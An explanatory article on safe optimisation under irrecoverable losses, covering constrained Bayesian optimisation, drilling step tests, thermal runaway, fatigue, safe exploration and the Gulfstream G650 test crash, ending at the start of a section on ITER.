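# Irrecoverable losses from safety-constraint violations in engineering optimisation

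## Optimising a real system by trial

Safe optimisation is the study of how to improve a machine, process or treatment by experiment when some experiments can do lasting damage. The experimenter runs the equipment at one setting, measures the result and uses the measurement to choose the next setting. Most poor settings only waste time, but a few break the equipment or injure someone, which no later success can undo. The experimenter usually cannot tell in advance exactly which settings are dangerous.

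Engineers call such a system a black box because they choose what goes in and measure what comes out, but have no formula that links the two. They therefore can't calculate the best setting, and have to try a setting to learn what it does. In their survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) add that trials are often "expensive", meaning that time or resources allow only ten to a few thousand of them. A machine with three dials and twenty positions on each has 8,000 settings, which is too many to try them all.

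The default approach to problems of this size is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the trials so far and uses the model to choose the next one. It requires very little knowledge of the machine. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that engineers can even tune a proprietary controller without seeing its inner workings, as long as they can change some of its parameters and observe the effect.

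### A drilling machine

In *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020) give the example of an engineer adjusting the parameters of an industrial drilling machine to make it drill faster. A few of the possible configurations might break the drill bits.

Drilling for oil, gas and geothermal heat is a full-sized version of the same task. The driller controls the weight on the bit (the load that presses its cutters into the rock), the speed of rotation and the flow of drilling fluid. The manual of the International Association of Drilling Contractors, IADC (2014), describes how to find a good weight by a "step test". In its example, the driller adds 5,000 lb at a time. Each of the first steps raises the drilling rate by 25 feet per hour, to 75 feet per hour at 15,000 lb. The next step adds only 10 feet per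 hour, and the one after that only 5. Somewhere past 15,000 lb the bit reaches its founder point, where clogging, vibration or another fault begins to waste part of the load. The best weight is close to that point.

The driller cannot look this weight up, because several faults can cause founder, they can appear in a different order as the weight rises, and a change in one control shifts the limit on another. IADC cites a field case in which better fluid flow raised the achievable rate from 120 to 500 feet per hour with the same bit. The drilling rate is also a poor warning of danger. In the worked example, the rate is still rising at 25,000 lb, well into the region where, according to the manual, the fault may be damaging the bit.

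*Drillers vs. Granite*, an article in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, describes step tests in granite at Utah FORGE, a geothermal test site funded by the US government. Crews added weight to the bit in 5,000-lb steps until their instruments showed signs of trouble, which starts as inefficient drilling and can end with a destroyed bit. The engineer who managed the wells recalled that the diamond-cutter bits he had earlier run in hard granite came out with their cutters broken off. On the first two wells, the crews stayed between 35,000 and 45,000 lb. On the third, they went up to 68,000 lb, the structural limit given by the bit's manufacturer. The longest run on a single bit grew from 742 feet on the first well to 2,100 feet on the last, and well times fell by more than half. The added weight explains only part of this improvement, because the crews also changed the cutters, the drill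 pipe and the drilling fluid.

The US Department of Energy's *Evaluation of Physics-Based Drilling and Alternative Bit Design* describes a 2023 to 2025 project at The Geysers, a geothermal field in California, where the team varied the drilling parameters to find what was limiting performance. Drilling rates improved in all three sections of the first well the team drilled successfully.

### The formal problem

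Written out, with x for the setting, the task is to

maximise f(x) subject to s(x) ≥ h and g(x) ≤ 0,

where f is the objective, s(x) ≥ h is a safety constraint and g(x) ≤ 0 is a feasibility constraint. A problem may have several constraints of each sort. This is the form that Kim and colleagues use in their survey. It describes the answer that the experimenter wants, and a further condition covers the trials made on the way there. Let Γ(x) equal 1 if a trial at x violates at least one safety constraint, and 0 otherwise. Then, as Marco and colleagues write it, the trials x₁ to x_T must satisfy

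Γ(x₁) + Γ(x₂) + … + Γ(x_T) ≤ B.

| Term | Meaning | In the drilling case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting x | One value for each control | Weight, rotation speed, fluid flow |
| Objective f(x) | The quantity to make as large as possible | Feet drilled per hour |
| Safety function s(x) and threshold h | A measure of safety and its lowest acceptable value | Strength the cutters have in reserve, and the smallest reserve the crew accepts |
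| Evaluation budget T | Largest total number of trials | Test steps the crew has time for |
| Failure budget B | Largest number of unsafe trials | Bits the crew can afford to break |
| Safe seed | A setting known to be safe before the search | A light weight that worked in the same rock nearby |
| Safe set | The settings that the method currently infers to be safe | Weights close to those that have worked |

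The run ends after T trials or after B + 1 failures, whichever comes first. B, the number of failures allowed, depends on how serious a failure is and is often zero.

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, use a simpler version in which one measured quantity is both the objective and the safety function, so any trial scoring below h is unsafe. This suits systems in which bad performance is itself the danger, but not the drill, whose speed can keep rising as its cutters come closer to breaking.

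An unsafe trial sometimes destroys the measurement that would have been most useful. A crew that breaks a bit learns that the load was too high, but not by how much. To handle such crashes, Kim and colleagues replace the safety reading of every unsafe trial with a fixed value of −1. The experimenter then gets a graded safety reading from safe trials but learns only that unsafe trials failed. The reading of f may also be missing.

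### Feasibility and safety

Feasibility and safety constraints both restrict which settings are acceptable, but they differ in what a violation does. Feasibility constraints cover what makes a setting useful in practice, such as the range of an instrument or a design requirement. Violating one wastes a trial, but the experimenter can carry on. Kim and colleagues note that any number of these violations is allowed, and that the usual response is to give the setting a poor score. Violating a safety constraint means broken experimental equipment or a dead patient, and too many safety violations end the run.

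A setting can therefore be feasible but unsafe, or safe but infeasible. Suppose the drilling contract caps fuel consumption. A combination of weight and speed that stays under the cap but snaps the cutters is feasible but unsafe. One that burns too much fuel but leaves the bit intact is safe but infeasible, and the crew may try it, record the fuel consumption and test another setting.

A constraint's formula alone does not determine whether every trial must satisfy it or only the final setting. Stenger and colleagues use the same example for both cases, a ceiling on how far a controlled machine overshoots its target. Only the final setting has to respect the ceiling if it is a matter of quality, but every trial has to if overshooting damages the hardware. In safe optimisation, an experimenter may therefore reasonably prefer a method that makes fewer unsafe trials, even if it finds a somewhat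 worse setting.

### Why prediction has to come before the trial

An ordinary optimiser may find out where a constraint lies by violating it. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) note in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* that an earlier method for unknown constraints did not treat the constraint as critical to safety, so it could try unsafe settings. Marco and colleagues observe that methods of this family do not limit the number of failures and can fail many times.

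Violations are tempting because they are an efficient source of information. For example, a bit might break above some fixed weight that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20,000 and 84,000 lb. An engineer who always tests the middle of the remaining range can locate the limit to within 1,000 lb in six trials, but each trial has an even chance of breaking a bit, so three bits break on average. Raising the weight in steps of 1,000 lb breaks at most one bit but takes about 32 trials on average. To break none, the engineer has to stop before the limit, which requires predicting what will happen at a weight that nobody has tried.

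Such a prediction requires an assumption about how the safety function behaves at untested settings. Most methods assume that similar settings give similar results.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), the standard deviation of the prediction, for every untried setting x. Near past trials, the prediction stays close to the measured values and σ is small. Further away, the prediction gradually returns to a default value and σ grows.

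The arithmetic is short when there is only one past trial. Let the default value be 0, the uncertainty before any trial be 1 and the measurement y be exact. The general formulas that Marco and colleagues give then reduce to

μ(x) = k·y and σ(x) = √(1 − k²),

where k is the assumed correlation between the tested setting and the new one. A common choice is k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), with d the distance between the two settings and ℓ a "length scale" that fixes how quickly the correlation fades.

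Suppose that a trial at 20,000 lb gives a safety reading of 1.5, on a scale where the threshold h is 0, and that the length scale is 10,000 lb. The model predicts 1.32 at 25,000 lb, with an uncertainty of 0.47, and 0.91 at 30,000 lb, with an uncertainty of 0.80. Both predictions are above the threshold, but a cautious experimenter uses a lower bound, μ − βσ, where β sets the degree of caution. With β = 2, the lower bound is about 0.4 at 25,000 lb and about −0.7 at 30,000 lb. The experimenter therefore adds 25,000 lb to the safe set but leaves out 30,000 lb, where the model estimates the chance of a violation at roughly one in eight.

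These figures depend on the length scale being right. If it were 5,000 lb, the numbers given for 30,000 lb would apply at 25,000 lb, so 25,000 lb would also drop out of the safe set. The choice of β matters too. Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications fix it at a rule-of-thumb value such as 2 or 3, which often voids the theoretical safety guarantee even if the resulting behaviour is still cautious.

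### The Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how fast a function can change. If s has Lipschitz constant L, its values at two settings differ by at most L times the distance between the settings. An experimenter who has measured s at one setting can therefore calculate its worst possible value at another.

Suppose that at 20,000 lb the cutters have at least 40% of their strength in reserve, that the crew wants never to go below 10%, and that the reserve falls by no more than 3 percentage points for each extra 1,000 lb. At 30,000 lb the reserve is then at least 40 − 3 × 10 = 10%, so every weight from 20,000 to 30,000 lb enters the safe set before the crew has tried the heavier ones. But if the true limit on the fall is 6 points per 1,000 lb, the guarantee holds only up to 25,000 lb, and a crew that trusted the lower figure could break the bit at 27,000 lb.

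In general, a new setting x counts as safe if some setting x′ already in the safe set satisfies

l(x′) − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h,

where l(x′) is a lower bound on the safety function at x′, often taken from a Gaussian process, and d is the distance between the two settings. The rule has nothing to work from until the safe set has at least one member, which is why these methods need a safe seed. It also needs a value for L, and Kim and colleagues call it a strong assumption in practice that anyone knows this value. An estimate that is too low puts the equipment at risk, while one that is too high shrinks the safe set and can stop progress altogether. Stenger and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation as ways to estimate it.

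Either kind of prediction works best with a reading that worsens before anything breaks. Drillers watch the energy spent per volume of rock, which tends to rise as cutting becomes less efficient, instead of measuring the cutters' reserve strength directly. This substitute is useful but ambiguous. JPT reports that on the third Utah well, the reading jumped to about twice the level needed to drill through granite. The crew traced the cause to drilling mud that was packing the cuttings into a hard mass, and the remedy was to change the fluid.

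### How common such tuning is

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published in 2025 or earlier, in which researchers used Bayesian optimisation to tune a controller or robot directly on hardware. Walking and other locomotion accounts for 28 of them and laboratory demonstrators for 26. Robot manipulation and medical devices have 17 each, industrial systems 11 and vehicles 5, with 8 in other areas; a few studies fall under more than one heading. The great majority tuned fewer than ten parameters. The studies also differ in how they treat violations during the search, and here too the categories overlap:

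| Formulation | Treatment of violations | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayesian optimisation | No unknown constraints in the formulation | 57 |
| Safe exploration | Every trial must satisfy the constraints | 16 |
| Unknown constraints | Only the final setting must satisfy them | 10 |
| Crash constraints | Some trials may fail and return no value for the objective | 5 |

The reviewers searched leading robotics and control venues and added other papers without aiming at completeness, so the counts describe published research and are weak evidence about practice in industry. The 57 machines in the first row may still have been vulnerable to damage, because an engineer can also protect hardware with fixed limits on the settings or with an operator ready to stop the trial. Work with a limited failure budget has no separate row. Stenger and colleagues class it as a special case of the search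 with unknown constraints, halfway to safe exploration, and cite only one application to robotics.

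## Why some violations cannot be undone

How many unsafe trials an experimenter can tolerate depends on the lasting damage each one does. The experimenter can nearly always return a control to its old position, but the equipment does not always return to its old state. A bent rod stays bent after the load comes off, and a chemical reaction can go on heating itself after the operator shuts off the heater.

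### Bending and breaking

A metal part under a light load stretches slightly and springs back when the load is removed, which is called elastic deformation. If the stress (force per unit of area) exceeds the metal's yield strength, the deformation is plastic, and the part no longer recovers its original shape. DoITPoMS's *Plastic deformation*, a teaching page from the University of Cambridge, explains that some materials have no distinct yield point, so engineers often use the stress that leaves 0.2% plastic deformation instead. Under a heavier load, the part reaches its ultimate tensile strength, the most stress it can carry, and begins to narrow at one spot, where it breaks if the pull continues.

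A steel rod one metre long that yields at 250 megapascals (MPa) stretches by 1 mm in a test at 200 MPa, then returns to its original length. A test at 300 MPa might stretch it by 20 mm. When the engineer removes the load, only the elastic part of the stretch, about 1.5 mm, disappears, and the rod stays 18.5 mm too long.

The overload also distorts later tests. According to Princeton University's *Plastic Deformation*, metal stressed past its yield point has a higher yield stress the next time, an effect called work hardening. The rod now yields at about 300 MPa, so a second test at 280 MPa causes no further permanent stretching, although it would permanently stretch a new rod. An experimenter who missed the first violation would wrongly record 280 MPa as safe.

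A workshop can sometimes straighten a bent part, but it usually has to scrap a broken one. How much warning comes before the break depends on the material's ductility, the amount of plastic deformation it undergoes before fracturing. Mild steel stretches visibly before it breaks, while the diamond cutters on a drill bit are brittle and can snap with almost no bending.

### Runaway

Some reactions release heat that speeds them up. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the rule of thumb that the rate of heat production doubles with every 10 °C rise. Cooling does not keep up because heat removal rises only linearly with temperature while heat production rises exponentially, according to the European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a series on lessons from chemical accidents.

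The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov worked out the consequences in the late 1920s. As Semenov (1942), in *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion*, sets out, the two quantities to compare are

heat produced = A·e^(−E/RT) and heat removed = χS(T − T₀).

T is the temperature of the mixture and T₀ is that of the vessel wall, both measured from absolute zero. E is the activation energy, which determines how steeply the reaction rate rises with temperature, and R is the gas constant. A combines the vessel's size, the concentration and the heat of the reaction. S is the wall's area, and χ measures how easily heat passes through the wall.

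In a made-up example of this balance, a reactor's coolant is at 40 °C and removes 1 kW of heat for every degree the mixture is above that temperature. The reaction produces 10 kW at 50 °C and follows the doubling rule.

| Mixture | Heat produced | Heat removed | What the mixture does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 °C | 7 kW | 5 kW | Warms towards 50 °C |
| 50 °C | 10 kW | 10 kW | Stays at 50 °C |
| 55 °C | 14 kW | 15 kW | Cools back to 50 °C |
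| 60 °C | 20 kW | 20 kW | Balances, but drifts away if disturbed |
| 70 °C | 40 kW | 30 kW | Heats up |
| 80 °C | 80 kW | 40 kW | Heats up faster |

The two curves cross at 50 °C and at 60 °C. After a small disturbance around 50 °C, the reactor returns to that temperature. Semenov observed that a mixture slightly cooler than the upper crossing falls back to the lower one, while a slightly hotter mixture explodes.

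Suppose that a fault pushes the mixture to 70 °C and the operator then repairs the fault. Every control is back at the setting it had when the reactor ran steadily at 50 °C, but the mixture keeps heating. Coolant below 30 °C could still stop the heating. Once the mixture reaches 80 °C, the coolant would have to be below 0 °C, and at 90 °C below −70 °C, so very soon no equipment on the site can cool the mixture enough.

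The "time of no return" in Salim and Sharratt's *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop* (2019) is the time between the loss of cooling and the mixture reaching its critical temperature, after which restored cooling can't bring it back. If the example reactor holds a tonne of a water-like mixture and its cooling stops at 50 °C, the mixture takes about 50 minutes to reach the critical temperature of 60 °C. Restoring the cooling after 55 minutes would therefore be too late to save the batch.

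Runaway also undermines the assumption that similar settings give similar results. Suppose an engineer speeds up the reaction by letting the coolant get warmer. With coolant at 38, 39 and 40 °C, the mixture settles at about 45, 47 and 50 °C. At 41 °C, the two curves no longer meet, so the mixture has no balance point and runs away from any starting temperature, although the engineer might have expected it to settle at about 54 °C. This happens even though the reaction rate changes smoothly throughout.

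Semenov located this limit by asking when the curves just touch. At that temperature they have the same height and the same slope, which gives

T − T₀ = RT²/E.

For an activation energy of 60,000 calories per mole and a wall at 700 K (427 °C), Semenov's formula puts a mixture at the edge of exploding when it has warmed itself to only about 16 degrees above the wall. In the example reactor the limit is about 14 degrees, and the mixture is already 10 degrees above its coolant in normal running.

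The same balance applies outside chemistry. Semenov reached the theory by analogy with electrical insulation. Current leaking through an insulator heats it, the heat makes it conduct better, and the larger current produces more heat until the material melts.

A runaway reaction ends when the reactants run out, but the European Commission warns that by then the mixture may be hot enough for a second reaction, in which the contents decompose and release more heat. Shutting the process down early does not always prevent a runaway. Salim and Sharratt note that operators had already shut off the steam and the stirrer before the 1976 release at Seveso in Italy, but heat left in the vessel's jacket started a slow decomposition that became a rapid runaway after seven hours.

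Lithium-ion batteries have a similar threshold. In *Experimental Study of Thermal Runaway Process of 18650 Lithium-Ion Battery*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) placed small cylindrical cells in an insulated copper tube and warmed them with a heating wire. Cells at 40% charge did not go into thermal runaway with 5 W of heating, but they did at 6 W and at every higher power tested, up to 40 W. The team ran each test at least three times, so the different results at 5 and 6 W are unlikely to be due to chance.

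The 6 W limit applies only to that tube and insulation. Semenov had already stressed that a substance has no fixed ignition temperature, because the temperature depends on how heat escapes. The limit also depends on the condition of the cell, and Liu and colleagues saw no runaway in a fully discharged cell even at 20 W. The trials below the limit were not harmless either, since the cell that received 5 W lost about 3 g, compared with an average of 5.4 g for those that ran away.

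The review *Cause and Mitigation of Lithium-Ion Battery Failure* uses the term "temperature of no return" for the point at which a battery's self-heating becomes unstoppable. A battery can approach this point very slowly. *Materials design for thermally improved safety in lithium-ion batteries* reports that the temperature at first rises by less than 0.05 °C per minute, for anything from minutes to days. A thermometer read every few minutes would barely show the rise. Once the violent stage begins, according to *Critical Perspectives on the Design of Polymeric Materials for Mitigating Thermal Runaway*, external measures have difficulty reaching the reactions in the core of the cell.

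### Accumulated damage

A part can also break under a load that it has already survived many times. Repeated loading starts a small crack and lengthens it a little with each cycle, a process called fatigue. To estimate how much life remains, engineers commonly use Miner's rule. If a part would survive N₁ cycles at one load and N₂ at another, and has so far gone through n₁ and n₂ of them, the rule predicts failure when

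n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = 1.

eFatigue's *Damage Summation Technical Background* explains that a part which has used half its life at one load has half left at any other. Palmgren and Miner developed this way of adding up damage in the first half of the twentieth century, and *Nonlinear Analysis of Gear Fatigue Damage Under Variable Load* describes it as the oldest and still the most widely used.

Suppose a part survives 10,000 cycles at a low load or 500 at a high load, and each test of a setting takes 20 cycles. A low-load test then uses 20/10,000 = 0.2% of the part's life, and a high-load test uses 20/500 = 4%. One part lasts for 500 low-load tests, 25 high-load tests, or any mixture whose fractions add up to 1, such as 10 high-load tests followed by 300 low-load ones.

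The methods described so far do not account for fatigue, because they treat safety as a property of the setting alone. Here the same high-load setting is safe in the first test and breaks the part by about the twenty-fifth. A Gaussian process fitted to the earlier results would assign the setting a higher and higher probability of being safe as the part approached failure. The experimenter therefore has to record how much life each test unit has left, as well as what happened at each setting.

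Miner's rule ignores the order of the loads, which is a known weakness. SolidWorks' *Theory of Cumulative Damage*, the documentation for a program that engineers use to design parts, explains that cracks start within a few cycles at high stress, whereas at low stress nearly all of a part's life passes before a crack forms. A few high-load tests at the beginning can therefore start a crack that later low-load tests only have to lengthen.

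Engineers have alternatives that take the order into account. Manson and Halford (1980), in *Practical Implementation of the Double Linear Damage Rule and Damage Curve Approach*, presented simple procedures for parts with complicated loading histories. The damage curve, in its usual form for two loads applied one after the other, gives the remaining life as

n₂/N₂ = 1 − (n₁/N₁)^p, with p = (N₁/N₂)^0.4.

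By Miner's rule, 10 high-load tests use 40% of the example part's life and leave enough for 300 low-load tests. By the damage curve, they leave enough for only about 120. If the 300 low-load tests come first, the part can then withstand 10 high-load tests by Miner's rule and about 20 by the damage curve.

Experiments support the worry about Miner's rule. Kalluri and Bonacuse (2000) ran fatigue tests at two load levels, with stretching and twisting in four different sequences. The linear rule generally overestimated how long the specimens would last. The damage curve did better, coming within a factor of two of the measured life for most of the tests. That is still rough, so an experimenter whose calculation allows 120 more tests would be wise to plan for 60.

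### Tissue that does not grow back

Skin and liver can regrow after moderate injury, but some human tissue cannot. When part of an adult's heart muscle dies, it leaves a scar, and the sensory hair cells of the inner ear do not grow back. Such injuries can come from crossing a threshold or from accumulated exposure. A single blast can destroy hair cells, and so can years of quieter noise.

Safety limits for noise use the same arithmetic as Miner's rule. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends no more than 8 hours a day at 85 decibels, and half as long for every 3 decibels above that. A worker who spends 4 hours at 85 decibels and 2 hours at 88 has used half of each allowance and reached the daily limit. Unlike a worn machine part, damaged inner-ear cells cannot be replaced. A hearing aid makes up for some of the hearing loss but does not restore the cells.

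### States with no way back

Equipment has a state, such as its temperature, length or amount of fatigue, and each action changes that state. A loss is permanent when no sequence of available actions can return the equipment to the state it was in before the loss.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) studies how a robot can explore without entering states it cannot recover from. It notes that most exploration methods assume ergodicity, meaning that any state can eventually be reached from any other, so the robot can eventually recover from any mistake. Most physical systems do not satisfy this assumption, because they would break before exploring very far.

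Two properties replace the assumption:

- **Reachability:** the experimenter can get to the state from a known safe state without passing through an unsafe one.
- **Returnability:** from the state, some sequence of actions leads back to a known safe state, again without passing through an unsafe one.

Moldovan and Abbeel called a plan that brings the robot home a "return policy". *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) defines exactly when a state is reachable and when it is returnable. Let next(z, a) be the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state z. A state z is reachable in one step from a set of safe states if z = next(z′, a) for some z′ in the set and some action a. It is returnable in one step if next(z, a) is in the set for some action a. Longer return routes repeat that step, using only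 states that satisfy the safety constraint. The robot may visit a new state only if that state is safe, reachable and returnable.

Turchetta and colleagues assume that the result of each action is known exactly. Moldovan and Abbeel allow for uncertainty by requiring that, whenever the experiment stops, the robot has a single plan that gets it home with at least a chosen probability δ. Suppose one of two paths leads home and the other is a dead end, but the robot can't tell which is which. A way home certainly exists, but any plan has only an even chance of working.

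Moldovan and Abbeel's main example is a Mars rover that can drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but can climb only 5 degrees without slipping. A rover that drives into a steep crater is undamaged and its instruments show no fault, but it cannot get out. They simulated 15,000 steps on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of real Martian terrain and measured how much the rover learned about the terrain's heights.

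| Required chance of getting home | Information gained about the terrain |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much. Caution still limited learning, since the rover that required only a 0.70 chance of return learned nearly five times as much as the one that required 0.98. These results come from one stretch of simulated terrain, so they do not settle which level is best, but they do show that preserving a way back can help exploration as well as restrict it. The safety requirement also had to account for uncertainty in the map. When Moldovan and Abbeel applied the 0.98 requirement to an average of the possible maps, the result was as poor as with no requirement.

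Most tuning of machines assumes that the equipment returns to the same condition between trials. Turchetta and colleagues note that earlier work on safe Bayesian optimisation allowed any setting to follow any other, which is reasonable only under this assumption. Fatigue violates it in every test, because accumulated damage never decreases. Strictly requiring a return to the original state would therefore rule out every fatigue test. Experimenters must instead accept a looser goal, such as returning to a state in which the part still works, and track how much of its life they use up.

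### Lost before the limit

A system can be past saving before it has visibly crossed any limit. Consider a vehicle travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

v²/2b = 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres,

where v is the speed and b the braking rate. If the wall is 20 metres away, the vehicle can't stop in time. With the brakes fully on, it hits the wall about 1.4 seconds later, at roughly 9 metres per second. Until then, a constraint that says only "do not touch the wall" is satisfied.

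A useful safety function has to include the speed. If d is the distance to the wall, the experimenter can require

s = d − v²/2b ≥ 0.

At 20 metres from the wall, this gives s = −5, so the violation shows up while the vehicle is still moving freely. To prevent it, the driver has to start braking at least 25 metres from the wall. A half-second delay before braking adds 10 metres, and a wet road that halves the braking rate raises the stopping distance from 25 to 50 metres. An experimenter who does not know the braking rate precisely has to use the lowest plausible value.

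The reactor is in the same position at 61 °C. Its walls may be able to withstand far higher temperatures, but with the coolant at 40 °C the reactor is already heating up towards them.

Learning by trial is a poor way to find such points. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. No method can guarantee a good result from trial alone, because the first trial is also the final decision. The experimenter needs another source of information, such as a model, an earlier test on similar equipment or, as Plaut and colleagues propose, a mentor.

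They also criticise measuring regret by comparing a method's results with the best choices still open to it, because this hides the loss. Once the method has entered "Hell", all its choices are equally bad, so by this measure it performs perfectly from then on. To count the loss, a score has to compare the method with one that never made the mistake.

### A four-step scale of loss

Whether a way back exists depends on the actions the experimenter has available, and some ways back cost more than others. Losses can be placed on a scale with four steps:

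| Step | How the experimenter recovers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resettable | Restarts the trial and loses only time | A simulation crashes |
| Repairable at a cost | Mends the same test unit | A workshop straightens a bent robot arm |
| Replaceable from stock | Fits another test unit | A drill bit breaks and the crew has spares |
| Irrecoverable | Has no action that restores the loss | An explosion destroys the only prototype |

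The line between violations that can be undone and those that cannot is not always sharp. Kim and colleagues describe the crash of a computationally intensive simulation as relatively innocuous, so an experimenter may allow many such crashes, but each one still uses up computing time.

How recoverable a loss is depends on who suffers it. Suppose a trial burns out an electric motor. A manufacturer with forty identical motors in stock can replace it. A university laboratory with only one might pay to have it rewound, but if the repair takes six weeks and the project ends in four, the motor is lost to that project. A team whose motor drives a rover on Mars can neither repair nor replace it.

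A permanent injury cannot be undone, whatever resources the experimenter has. If a volunteer loses their hearing, the laboratory can hire someone else and continue the experiment, but that does not restore the first volunteer's hearing.

The same kind of loss can also become harder to recover from during a single series of trials. A drilling crew with five bits can replace each of the first four that break. When the fifth breaks, the drilling stops unless someone can deliver another.

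## Machines damaged or put at risk during tuning and testing

Aviation has some of the most complete records of tests that ended in irrecoverable loss, because public investigators examine fatal crashes even when a private company was flying the aircraft. Fusion laboratories, accelerator operators and robotics groups more often write about damage they hope to avoid.

### The Gulfstream G650

On 2 April 2011, an experimental Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a take-off test at Roswell, New Mexico, killing both pilots and both flight test engineers on board. Gulfstream was trying to keep the new jet's take-off distance short. *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, explains what the test team was looking for and why it misjudged the danger.

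Gulfstream had guaranteed that the G650 would take off within 6,000 feet, give or take 8%. The distance depends on V2, the speed the aircraft reaches by the time it is 35 feet above the ground with one engine out. A lower V2 needs less runway. In tests the G650 kept exceeding its planned speed at 35 feet, so the team varied how hard and how abruptly the pilot pulled on the control column to raise the nose, and how long the nose stayed at 9° before rising further.

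The safety constraint concerned the angle of attack, which is the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. Above a certain angle the air no longer follows the wing and the wing stalls, losing lift. If α is the angle of attack, the team needed

s = α_stall − α ≥ 0

throughout each take-off. The instruments measured α well. The team's value for α_stall was wrong.

A wing stalls at a lower angle near the ground than in free air. Gulfstream had estimated the reduction at 2°, based on wind-tunnel tests and earlier aircraft. In March 2011, the engineer leading the tests revised the figure to about 1.6° after misinterpreting data from previous flights. Under the conditions of the accident, the G650 would have stalled at 14.7° in free air, so the team expected it to stall at 13.1° near the ground, but the right wing stalled at about 11.2°.

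The same error meant that the stall warning would come too late. The warning came from a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when a stall is near. The engineers had recently raised its trigger angle from the equivalent of 11.6° to 12.3° because it kept going off and spoiling test runs. By their figures, this cut the margin before a stall from 1.5° to 0.8°. In fact, the stall angle was 1.1° below the new setting and 0.4° below the old one. Gulfstream also planned an automatic limiter to keep the aircraft below the stall angle, but had not finished the software, so the team flew without it.

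#### Two earlier stalls

The G650 had already stalled on take-off twice.

| Test | Predicted stall angle near the ground | Actual stall angle | Team's explanation before the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 88, November 2010 | 12.2° | 11.6° | The pilot raised the nose too far |
| Flight 132, March 2011 | 12.2° | 11.0° | The aircraft slipped sideways while a stabilising system was off |
| Flight 153, April 2011 | 13.1° | 11.2° | (fatal accident) |

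On flights 88 and 132, the aircraft rolled 8° to the right just after leaving the ground, without a command from the pilot. Each time, the crew lowered the nose and recovered. After the first roll, they repeated the test immediately.

The pilots of flight 132 initially thought the aircraft had stalled, and the lead engineer had the same concern. But the recorded angle of attack was only 11.5°, and the engineer believed that no stall could happen below 13°. The engineer and a senior test pilot therefore settled on another cause, using the wrong estimate of the stall angle to reject evidence against that estimate. The NTSB found that the data from these flights were enough to work out the true stall angle.

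Gulfstream had been more thorough in an earlier programme. When a GIV jet rolled during a take-off test and its wingtip struck the runway, the company analysed the event and found that the jet had stalled at an angle 2° below the free-air value. One possible reason for the difference is that nothing touched the ground on flights 88 and 132. The company's chief test pilot suggested another, that government officials had taken part in the earlier tests.

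#### The last three runs

The team attempted twelve take-offs on the day of the accident. The first eleven exceeded their target speed by 4 to 12 knots. The pilot held the nose at 9° for less and less time to bring the speed down.

On the tenth take-off, the aircraft was 7 knots too fast, compared with 12 on the run before. Its nose had passed 9° before it left the ground and reached 11° half a second after lift-off. The nose then stayed between 11° and 11.5° for about a second, and the NTSB believes this brief pause probably prevented a stall. The team could see that the speed had improved but had no reading that showed how little margin remained.

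At a briefing the day before, the lead engineer had told the team to abandon a take-off if the nose reached 11° during the initial part. This rule might have stopped them, but nobody had specified when the initial part ended, and a normal climb eventually requires more than 11°. Gulfstream's pilots and engineers later gave different accounts of when the limit applied.

The eleventh run, with one engine idling, was 9 knots too fast. On the twelfth, the pilot did not pause at 9°. The right wing stalled 0.2 seconds after the last main wheels left the runway. The stick shaker started 1.7 seconds later, and about 0.4 seconds after that the wingtip hit the ground. The pilot had turned the controls fully against the roll and pushed the nose down, but the wing remained stalled. The aircraft slid off the runway into a concrete structure, which broke open a fuel tank. The crew could have survived the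 impact, but the fire killed them.

#### A target that nobody could reach

After the accident, Gulfstream used a computer simulation to recalculate V2 for the same conditions and got 150 knots. The team had been aiming for 135. The NTSB concluded that no take-off technique acceptable to the regulator could have achieved the original targets.

The mistake came from a 2002 rule change, in which regulators redefined the minimum V2. Gulfstream chose the lowest value the new rule allowed, assuming from experience with an older aircraft that the G650 could fly that slowly at 35 feet. When the tests kept missing the target, the team blamed the technique and tried a more aggressive one. A simulation before the flights could have exposed the error without putting anyone at risk.

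A correct target speed would also have made the wrong stall angle less dangerous. An aircraft flying faster can support its weight at a smaller angle of attack, so it stays further from the stall. The NTSB therefore notes that a team can run such tests safely without knowing the exact stall angle, provided it has calculated the speeds correctly. In its recommendations, the board also asked the US aviation regulator to warn other manufacturers about the accident, because they too might overestimate how well a wing performs near the ground.

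The four deaths were irrecoverable, but Gulfstream recovered most of its other losses. It had been flying five experimental G650s, so it still had aircraft to test. It suspended take-off tests until the end of 2011, raised the take-off speeds, and increased the maximum engine thrust by 5% to limit the extra runway length needed. The G650 received certification in September 2012, about a year later than planned.

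### ITER's allowance for disruptions

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a hot, electrically charged gas called a plasma. Operators try to raise the current and energy of the plasma without letting it escape. ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, is meant to run with a plasma current of up to 15 million amperes (MA).

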